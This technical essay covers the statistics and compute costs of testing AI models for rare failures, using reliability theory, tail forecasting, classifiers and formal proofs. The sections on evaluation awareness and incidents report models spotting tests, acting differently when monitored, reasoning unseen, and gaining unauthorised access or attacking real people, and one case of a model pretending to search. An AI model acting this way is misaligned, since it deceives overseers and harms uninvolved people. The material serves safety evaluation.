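Engineers of safety-critical software encountered this bound decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because it still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

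Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to reveal a rare software failure. Software handles any given input either correctly or incorrectly and doesn't wear out, but its failures look random because its inputs arrive unpredictably. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour mission is 10⁻⁹, the average time to the first failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still leave an average wait of 114 years.

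Finding and fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Frequent bugs show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, almost 12 times as much testing raised the estimated time between failures by a factor of only 3.7. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, so the tester needs another long run without failures after each fix. The same presumably applies when a developer retrains an AI model to remove a failure.

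The 95% in the black-box bound is easy to misread. It means that a system with failure rate ε would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a system that has passed is 95% likely to be safe, which also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini therefore use a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For a tester with no useful prior knowledge, the chance that a system survives a further time t after running cleanly for t₀ is

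t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. If we count uses instead of hours, 3 million failure-free trials would give about a 0.3% chance that the next billion uses are all failure-free. A tester who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must have been nearly convinced of that before the test began.

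Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software requires. The alternatives were to accept a lower standard or to give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they found neither appealing. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded that nobody had a way to validate such requirements for complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

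### Running the trials and judging them

AI models can be tested faster than flight controllers. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If a system received one input a month in service and each test took a tenth of a second, their requirement would take only 16 days to check. A chatbot is a bit like this, because its developer can run thousands of conversations at once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people already query language models billions of times a day. A large developer could therefore probably run 3 billion trials.

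Judging the results is harder. If an automated judge detects only half of the failures, the test needs twice as many trials. No number of trials can rule out a kind of failure that the judge never detects. A judge that wrongly flags one clean trial in 10,000 would also produce 300,000 false alarms in 3 billion trials, and someone would have to investigate them.

A search for rare failures can involve hundreds of millions of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. After finding the fourth case in that set, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs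 of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, because most of those transcripts came from quite different tasks.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer trials

The black-box bound applies to a tester who can only wait for failures to happen. Importance sampling makes failures more frequent during testing, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for the increase.

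Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain question once in 10,000 tries. A tester who draws 500 ordinary samples has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. Now suppose an altered version of the model gives the same harmful answers one time in five, or about 100 times in 500 samples. Each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, so the tester counts each one as 1/2,000 of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 samples, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's failure rate.

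Angell and colleagues make the altered version by steering the model. They compare its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to its activity while it writes. In their experiments, this method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The method requires the model's weights, a reliable judge, and an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. If steering produces one kind of harmful answer but rarely another, the estimate will usually leave out the second kind.

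A different approach splits a rare event into less rare stages. If one answer in ten is longer than some limit, one in ten of those is longer than a higher limit, and so on, then six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) started each stage by making small changes to prompts that passed the previous one. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries and no access to the model's weights.

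This works only if there are near misses leading up to the failure. Failures defined by answer length have them, but a backdoor triggered only by an exact password might have none. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues caution against treating the results as failure rates in real use.

#### Forecasting from the tail

The tester can also extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each of several hundred queries would produce a given harmful output, even when the model usually refused. They then looked at how the highest probability rose as they added queries.

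Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest probability of failure among n queries, −log p typically falls as a power of n. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved when the number of queries grew tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. A tester could therefore predict a serious failure without having seen one. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the power law to the ten highest probabilities.

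The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For dangerous chemical and biological information, they were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding what to fix, but they fall well short of guaranteeing that rare failures won't occur.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword as a stand-in for harm. Angell and colleagues instead used their estimates of the probability of any harmful answer, and could then use a small set of queries to predict the highest risk in a larger set of new ones.

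Both methods assume that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most three orders of magnitude, with test and deployment queries from the same source. Going from a thousand queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, since a model that fits at moderate failure rates may not fit at very low ones. Checking whether it does requires the trials that the tester wants to avoid.

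### Structural knowledge and proof

Knowing how a system works can replace a huge number of trials. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on every output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testing each version to a failure rate of one in a million is feasible, so the voting system seems to reach ultra-high reliability with almost no further testing.

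The result holds only if failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two versions each have a 10% chance of failing on the hardest 1% of inputs, independently of each other, and never fail on the rest. Each version then fails on average once in 1,000 runs, and both fail together once in 10,000. That is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all inputs.

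Testing how rarely two versions of a program fail together is as hard as ruling out rare failures in a single version. If both fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test will most likely show no joint failures. A developer who uses one AI model to monitor another faces the same difficulty, because a situation that makes one model fail may well make the other fail too.

Structural knowledge can also be wrong. The incidents that Anthropic investigated happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had misconfigured them. An argument that a model cannot do harm because it has no internet connection depends on the evidence that the connection is missing.

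A developer's record can also give some confidence, but not much. If all n earlier products of a method succeeded and the tester knows nothing else, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2) by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. After ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh is safe would be 11/12, assuming it resembles the others.

A proof covers every input, so it requires no trials. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof may contain an error, and that the formal description it applies to may not match the real system and its surroundings. Computer-checked proofs have greatly reduced the risk of error. The possible mismatch is still a serious problem for AI, since most claims about behaviour are not defined exactly enough to prove.

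### When tests do not resemble use

The black-box bound applies only to the failure rate under test conditions. Suppose a model passes 3 million trials, but one real use in 1,000 involves a kind of request that the tests left out, and the model fails on 1% of those requests. Its failure rate in use is at least one in 100,000, ten times the rate that the test seemed to rule out. Running more trials of the same kind would not reveal these failures.

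Similar trials also provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. If three million trials consist of 1,000 prompts with 3,000 answers to each, they sample only 1,000 prompts, so they can rule out only that more than about 0.3% of prompts are dangerous. A prompt's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful questions without trying to trick the target model. For one question about belittling people, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst of 25 rewordings.

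One remedy is to test on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had with earlier OpenAI models. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not match the real product closely enough.

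Even with realistic prompts, finding rare failures takes many trials. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell tests from real use could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. The derivation of 3/ε assumes that the failure rate ε is the same in both settings, so it does not apply to such a model.

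Models can often easily tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to make the tests recognizable. The rates at which it labelled simulated deployments as tests were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use, which is a strong reason to prefer simulated deployments to traditional evaluations.

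Newer models often raise the possibility themselves that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

This figure shows that the evaluation was a poor sample of how the model acts when it has no such suspicion. In the worst case, only the other 4% of trials show how it acts then, so the tester would need 25 times as many trials, or 75 million, to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. Even this could be too few, because a model can have a suspicion without writing it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a rapid improvement in unwritten reasoning. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems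 that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for models tested earlier.

The 96% does not show that the model's suspicion changed its behavior. A model can consider the possibility that it is in a test without believing it, and even a model that believes it could still act as it normally would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this unchanged behavior evaluation invariance and argues that it matters more than awareness.

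Some evidence suggests that awareness affects behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes acted differently depending on whether they were being monitored. Anthropic's own audit, which cheema discusses, examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts, the reviewers connected such signs to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

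During a security test by AISI in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought it was in a simulation. A failure is therefore still informative when a model suspects it is being tested, but a clean result from such a model is much weaker evidence.

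Later models behaved better, but *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the evaluation. Running the same tasks with and without the cues that reveal a test could help settle this, but rare failures would require many trials. Detecting even a doubling of the failure rate takes roughly 20/ε trials in each condition, about seven times the basic bound.

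## What generating and checking AI outputs cost today

Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate takes about 3 million trials without a failure, so the price of each trial matters. Most of that price is for running chips, which use far more energy than the Landauer bound.

### Where a chip's energy goes

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, compiled data on how much energy processors use for each basic task, then estimated how much more energy-efficient conventional chips could become. CMOS chips, which include almost all processors on sale, use energy mainly to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, but they also constantly leak a little current.

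According to NVIDIA's specifications for its Vera Rubin systems, on sale in 2026, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin chips, which can together perform 1.4 × 10²¹ four-bit operations a second. The whole site therefore uses 71 femtojoules (71 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per operation. NVIDIA also lists a speed of 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, but only for models in which many of the numbers are zero.

The other figures in this table, apart from the Landauer bound, come from Ho and colleagues:

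| Operation | Energy | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one random bit at the Landauer bound | 0.0000029 fJ | 1 |
| Four-bit operation, estimated limit for CMOS | 0.21 fJ | 74,000 |
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 fJ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| Four-bit operation, Vera Rubin site | 71 fJ | 25 million |
| 16-bit operation, arithmetic only | 150 fJ | 52 million |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 600 fJ | 210 million |
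| Reading one bit from main memory | 5,000 fJ | 1.7 billion |
| Moving one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 fJ | 350 million to 3.5 billion |

By these figures, fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes over 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it, because of the energy needed to send it over wires. To send a bit, a chip charges or discharges a wire, which takes ½CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt.

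A wire's capacitance grows with its length but hardly changes when the wire gets thinner. In the industry reports that Ho and colleagues examined, capacitance per unit length stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022, while transistors kept shrinking. At 0.7 volts, switching a wire one centimetre long takes about 0.5 picojoules. Switching a wire to the next transistor, about 100 nanometres away, takes 100,000 times less. Arithmetic mostly uses short wires, while data from memory has to travel from another chip.

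With an older type of transistor, a chip the size of NVIDIA's 2022 H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would lose about 520 watts to leakage, or three-quarters of the H100's power. Newer transistor shapes reduce this to about a hundredth of a watt.

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit by assuming that a very energy-efficient chip switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors per four-bit operation, each using 10 to 350 times kT ln 2 of energy. A switch with much less energy than that would be unreliable, because thermal noise could flip it. Charging the wires takes roughly as much energy as switching the transistors. Averaged over the range of assumptions, the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five in either direction.

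This limit is an estimate for one technology, not a proven minimum. It excludes reversible, optical and analogue hardware, for example. Ho and colleagues put the H100 about 207 times short of the limit. A Vera Rubin site is about 340 times short, but that figure includes cooling, networking and other equipment that the estimate leaves out.

### The energy of one query

The 0.31 watt-hours per trial in the table of failure rates comes from Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*. They simulated queries to three open models with more than 200 billion parameters each, running on H100 servers. Each query had 500 input tokens, and the median answer was 300 tokens.

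The energy used per token is a server's power, including overhead for cooling and power losses, divided by the number of tokens it generates per second. For example, a server that draws 7 kilowatts, plus 20% overhead, and generates 2,300 tokens per second uses about 3.7 joules per token. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes 1,100 joules, or 0.31 watt-hours.

The middle half of the simulated queries used between 0.16 and 0.60 watt-hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, and Google measured 0.24 for a typical request to its Gemini app. Oviedo and colleagues all work for Microsoft, which sells AI services, but independent measurements of the same open models mostly fall within their ranges. Some well-known estimates are 4 to 20 times higher because they assume servers that, unlike commercial ones, don't process many requests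 together.

Long reasoning takes much more energy. With a median answer of 5,000 tokens, the median query used 3.91 watt-hours, about 13 times as much. Serving a billion ordinary queries a day would take about 0.7 gigawatt-hours, and making one in ten of them a long reasoning query would raise this to 1.7. (The first figure is more than a billion times the median because a minority of long answers pulls up the average, and because it includes spare servers and networking.)

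Electricity costs much less than hardware. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, while running it at full power for five years took about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the same rates, the 3 billion trials needed to rule out a one-in-a-billion failure rate would take about $93,000 of electricity at the median energy per trial, and about $1 million of hardware. A large developer could afford this, though trials with long reasoning would cost over ten times as much.

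### The gap to the Landauer bound

Erasing the standard answer of 1,000 tokens, or 17,000 bits, takes at least 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The median query uses 1,100 joules, about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as much, but its answer has only 300 tokens. At 3.7 joules per token, generating the standard answer would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum energy for erasing it.

It helps to see where such a large number comes from. The largest standard model in the study, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, used a median of 0.39 watt-hours, or about 4.7 joules per token. A model like this performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token, a multiplication and an addition. The standard answer therefore takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations:

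| What the energy is for | Joules | Multiple of the erasure minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the answer at the Landauer bound | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 |
| Moving the answer to another chip once, at 10 picojoules per bit | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| The model's arithmetic at the estimated CMOS limit | 0.17 | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| The model's arithmetic at a Vera Rubin site's full rated speed | 58 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
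| Writing the answer on H100 servers | 4,700 | 10²⁰ |

About half of those 20 orders of magnitude come from the number of operations, since the model performs nearly 50 billion for each bit of the answer. The other half comes from the hardware, which uses about 2 billion times kT ln 2 per operation. Better chips can reduce only the energy per operation. Even a perfect CMOS chip running the same model would use a million billion times the erasure minimum.

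The H100 servers used about 5.8 picojoules per operation, eight times what the chip alone uses for a 16-bit operation at full speed. Oviedo and colleagues assumed eight-bit arithmetic, which uses less energy, so the real gap is larger. Some of the extra energy goes to cooling and other parts of the server. The chips also spend much of their time waiting for data.

Newer machines waste less of that time. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Vera Rubin systems process up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the company's previous generation when running coding agents on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The outside firm that designed the test has not yet reviewed this result. NVIDIA also reports an improvement of up to 15 times from the H100's generation to the one just before Vera Rubin. Multiplying the two best cases gives a factor of 450, which would still leave a gap of over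 10¹⁷.

### Why reading takes less than writing

Checking an answer usually involves much more reading than writing. This favours the checker because a language model costs less per token when reading than when writing, even though each token takes about the same amount of arithmetic.

The difference comes from memory. Suppose a model with 70 billion four-bit parameters runs on one Rubin chip. The parameters take up 35 gigabytes, and the chip can fetch 19.2 terabytes a second, so fetching all of them takes 1.8 milliseconds. At the chip's rated speed, the arithmetic for one token takes only 4 microseconds.

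The model generates one token at a time and has to fetch all its parameters again for each one. Generating 1,000 tokens for a single user therefore takes at least 1.8 seconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for almost all of that time. Processing 1,000 existing tokens takes about 4 milliseconds, because the model fetches each parameter once and uses it for every token.

Reading a text also takes less energy than writing it for one user. At 5 picojoules per bit, fetching the model's parameters once takes 1.4 joules, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.01 joules at the Vera Rubin site's rate. A model writing for one user has to fetch the parameters for every token, but a model reading the text can fetch them once for the whole text.

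Operators reduce the difference by writing answers for many users at once, so that each fetch serves all of them. In this example, about 450 simultaneous conversations would keep the arithmetic units busy. But the chip also stores data about the earlier text in each conversation, which it has to fetch separately for every user. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) calls these fetches the main bottleneck for long conversations. Oviedo and colleagues also attribute the high energy of long reasoning partly to servers handling fewer conversations at once.

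Measurements of energy per token therefore depend heavily on how the operator runs the model. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* collects results for models with about 65 billion parameters on H100 chips:

| Setup | Joules per token |
|---|---|
| 16-bit parameters, 8 requests at once | 3.5 |
| Four-bit parameters, 8 requests at once | 1.2 |
| Compressed conversation data, 24 requests at once | 1.1 |

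These figures come from different experiments, so they show only roughly how much each change helps. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) similarly notes that whole clusters can produce very different amounts of output depending on their configuration.

As a rule of thumb, a busy chip writes about a fifth as many tokens per second as it reads, and AI companies often charge about five times as much per token for output as for input. If reading one token costs one unit, writing the standard 1,000-token answer costs 5,000. A checker of the same size that reads the answer and writes a ten-token verdict costs 1,050 units, or 21% as much. If the checker first writes a critique twice as long as the answer, it costs about 11,000 units, more than twice the cost of writing the answer.

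At 3.7 joules per written token, the short check would use very roughly 800 joules. The minimum for a reversible check that leaves one bit to erase is about 3 × 10²³ times lower.

### Splitting a budget between solving and checking

Anyone with a fixed amount of computing can use it to produce more answers or check the ones they have. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal et al., 2025) compares these options on problems with a single right answer.

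In the first method, the model solves the same problem many times and a program picks the most common answer. This is majority voting, and it involves no checking. In the second, the model also writes several critiques of each solution, each ending in a verdict, and a program picks the solution with the best average. If the model writes S solutions and V critiques of each, and a critique is λ times as long as a solution, the total compute is

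C(S, V) = S(1 + λV),

where one unit is the compute for writing one solution. The formula leaves out reading, which makes the checks look slightly cheaper than they are.

For example, suppose a model writes four solutions and eight critiques of each, and each critique is twice as long as a solution. If one solution is one unit, the total is 4 × (1 + 2 × 8) = 68 units, of which solving takes 4 and checking takes 64. With the same 68 units, the model could instead have written 68 solutions and chosen an answer by vote.

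Singhi and colleagues ran their main comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 128 competition problems from MATH, a high-school mathematics dataset. They trained a copy of the model to check solutions by writing critiques, using examples from the stronger GPT-4o. Checking matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But once they counted the compute for the critiques, checking needed 8 times as much compute to match voting. With 128 times as much compute, it beat the best result from voting by 3.8%.

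Checking became worthwhile only beyond about 128 solutions, where voting stopped improving. It helped most on hard problems, where the right answer may be in the minority. The general pattern also held for other model families, a 70-billion-parameter model, and science questions. As the compute budget grew, the best results came from increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of critiques per solution. The exponent for solutions was 1.5 to 2 times the exponent for critiques.

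The exact multiples probably don't apply to current models, which solve these problems easily. More fundamentally, this isn't a general case against checking, because voting works only if a program can tell when two answers agree, as it can with numbers. A program can't pick the most common of 68 different reports. Voting also fails whenever the model makes the same mistake most of the time, including when it does so on purpose.

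#### Small checkers that only read

A checker can score a solution without writing a critique. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to read a solution once and output a single score. The solutions came from a 32-billion-parameter model, and the checker saw only the final write-up, without the long reasoning that came before it.

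For 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest, the average compute was:

| Task | FLOPs | Share of solving |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 100% |
| Scoring each one with the small checker | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2% |
| Writing one critique of each with a 32-billion-parameter checker | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | Over 150% |

Choosing the solution with the highest score gave the right answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for majority voting. With more solutions, a wrong one was more likely to get a very high score. Combining the scores with the vote reached 69.1%, which was 2.5 percentage points better than voting alone and used 2% more compute.

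On a single H100, this combination beat written critiques when the time limit per problem was below about 22 minutes, but the critiques did better with more time. A check that uses little compute seems to be a good supplement to other evidence, but I wouldn't rely on one as the only safeguard.

#### Checking only where it is likely to pay

Another way to save is to decide which answers deserve an expensive check. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study a system that scores every candidate cheaply, then pays for full checks until one candidate passes. If the system knows how likely each score is to lead to a pass, the best policy is to check a candidate only when its chance of passing is above a threshold τ. The threshold satisfies

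c_ver × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × c_rew.

Here c_rew is the cost of producing and scoring a candidate, c_ver is the cost of a full check, h is the probability that a candidate passes, given its score, and E is the average over candidates. The expected total cost is c_ver/τ.

Suppose a candidate costs 1 unit and a full check costs 10. Half of the candidates get a high score and pass half the time, while the others pass only one time in 20. The equation becomes 10 × ½ × (0.5 − τ) = τ, so τ is about 0.42 and the system should check only the high-scoring candidates. Finding one that passes then costs 24 units on average, compared with 40 if the system checked every candidate.

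In practice, the system doesn't know these probabilities. Dughmi and colleagues therefore designed a policy that starts with a few candidates, checks those with the highest scores, and gradually increases both numbers if nothing passes. They prove that its expected cost is at most 154 times the optimum. That guarantee is weak, but in experiments the best fixed policy cost 2.9 times as much as theirs on problems from the HMMT mathematics contest and 5.5 times as much on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. Both policies always found a correct answer, because the comparison left out problems for which the model never produced one.

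Most of the saving comes from giving easy and hard problems different budgets. With the same average budget as the adaptive policy, the best fixed policy succeeded in only 74.4% of the mathematics trials and 88% of the programming trials.

The guarantee assumes that an output with a higher score is never less likely to pass. Dughmi and colleagues show that without some assumption like this, any policy can spend far more than the optimal one. The assumption is reasonable for accidental errors but much less safe if the generator has learned what raises the score, because its worst answers might then score highest.

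### Safety classifiers on deployed models

AI companies already run automatic checks alongside their models. Anthropic uses classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased compute by 23.7%, and the new version would add roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic.

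Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how the overhead fell, in several stages:

| System | Compute overhead, first version = 100 |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output | 100 |
| One larger classifier that reads both together | 150 |
| A small classifier for everything, a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 |
| A probe for everything, a larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 |

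The last system was also the hardest for testers to get around, so the saving didn't come from accepting weaker protection.

The two-stage systems work because most conversations are harmless. In the third row, the small classifier is about a third of the size of the larger one and passes on about 10% of the traffic. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, running the small one on all traffic takes 0.33 units and running the larger one on the traffic passed to it takes 0.1, for a total of 0.43. A more efficient larger classifier and other engineering improvements account for the rest of the reduction.

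Many false alarms are also acceptable in the first stage, because a flag only leads to a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of checking in stages to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that used little compute rejected most candidates.

In the last row, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds the results to score how harmful the conversation looks. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, over 20,000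 times as many.

During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. Those cases use nearly all of the remaining compute.

At 1% of the energy used for answering, screening a billion ordinary queries a day would take about 7 megawatt-hours, compared with 700 megawatt-hours for answering them. The classifiers only look for certain kinds of dangerous content and don't check whether an answer is correct. A probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, so an outside checker can't use one without the developer's help.

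### Computer-checked mathematics

The largest difference between solving and checking comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a smooth fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. Quanta Magazine reports that a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof using a model that is not public. They took about 88 hours, and OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to The Next Web.

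OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that translating the proof into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one that found the proof.

Those 17 hours include writing the formal proof, so the final check took only part of them. The search took about 880,000 agent-hours. The checking program only tests whether each step of the finished proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the agents' failed attempts add nothing to its work. Anyone with a copy of the proof can run the same check without trusting OpenAI or its models.

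The formal proof is a certificate, and most of the effort lies in producing it. John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) describes writing such proofs as extremely tedious until very recently. Formal verification can still delay results. When the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced related work in the same week, three results had Lean-verified proofs, but he held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

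Electricity was probably a minor expense in the Navier–Stokes effort too. OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*. Even if each message used ten times as much energy as a long reasoning query, the total would be about 106 megawatt-hours, which costs roughly $10,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The Lean check confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, labelled A to D, and a solution to any of them counts. OpenAI's result settles C and D, but to know that, someone has to compare the formal statement and the definitions it uses with the official wording.

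## Human time as a limit on checking

People still have to compare a formal statement with the official wording of a problem, and to judge most advice, reports and plans. They do this far more slowly than AI models write. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second.

### Where the ten bits come from

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech, treat a person as a channel that turns information from the senses into actions. The information rate is

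I = H(A) − H(A|C).

H(A) is the entropy of the person's possible actions in the next second. H(A|C) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. If the person makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero.

Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Most people are slower. According to The New York Times (2024), volunteers in a large typing study averaged 51 words per minute, or about 4 bits per second.

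Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other tasks:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (record holder) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when a lamp flashes | About 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards (record holder) | 17.7 |
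| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects within half a second | 30 to 50 |

The figure for cards, for example, comes from the record holder, who memorised the order of a deck, one of roughly 2²²⁶ possible orders, in 12.74 seconds. Zheng and Meister consider some of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the senses take in far more than a person acts on.

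Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'* that slow fingers don't explain the limit, because perception alone runs at about the same speed. The speedcuber in the table spent 5.5 seconds looking at the cube and a little over 7 seconds solving it. If hands were the bottleneck, looking should have taken a much smaller share of the time.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. But Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and checking an AI's work is mostly a conscious task.

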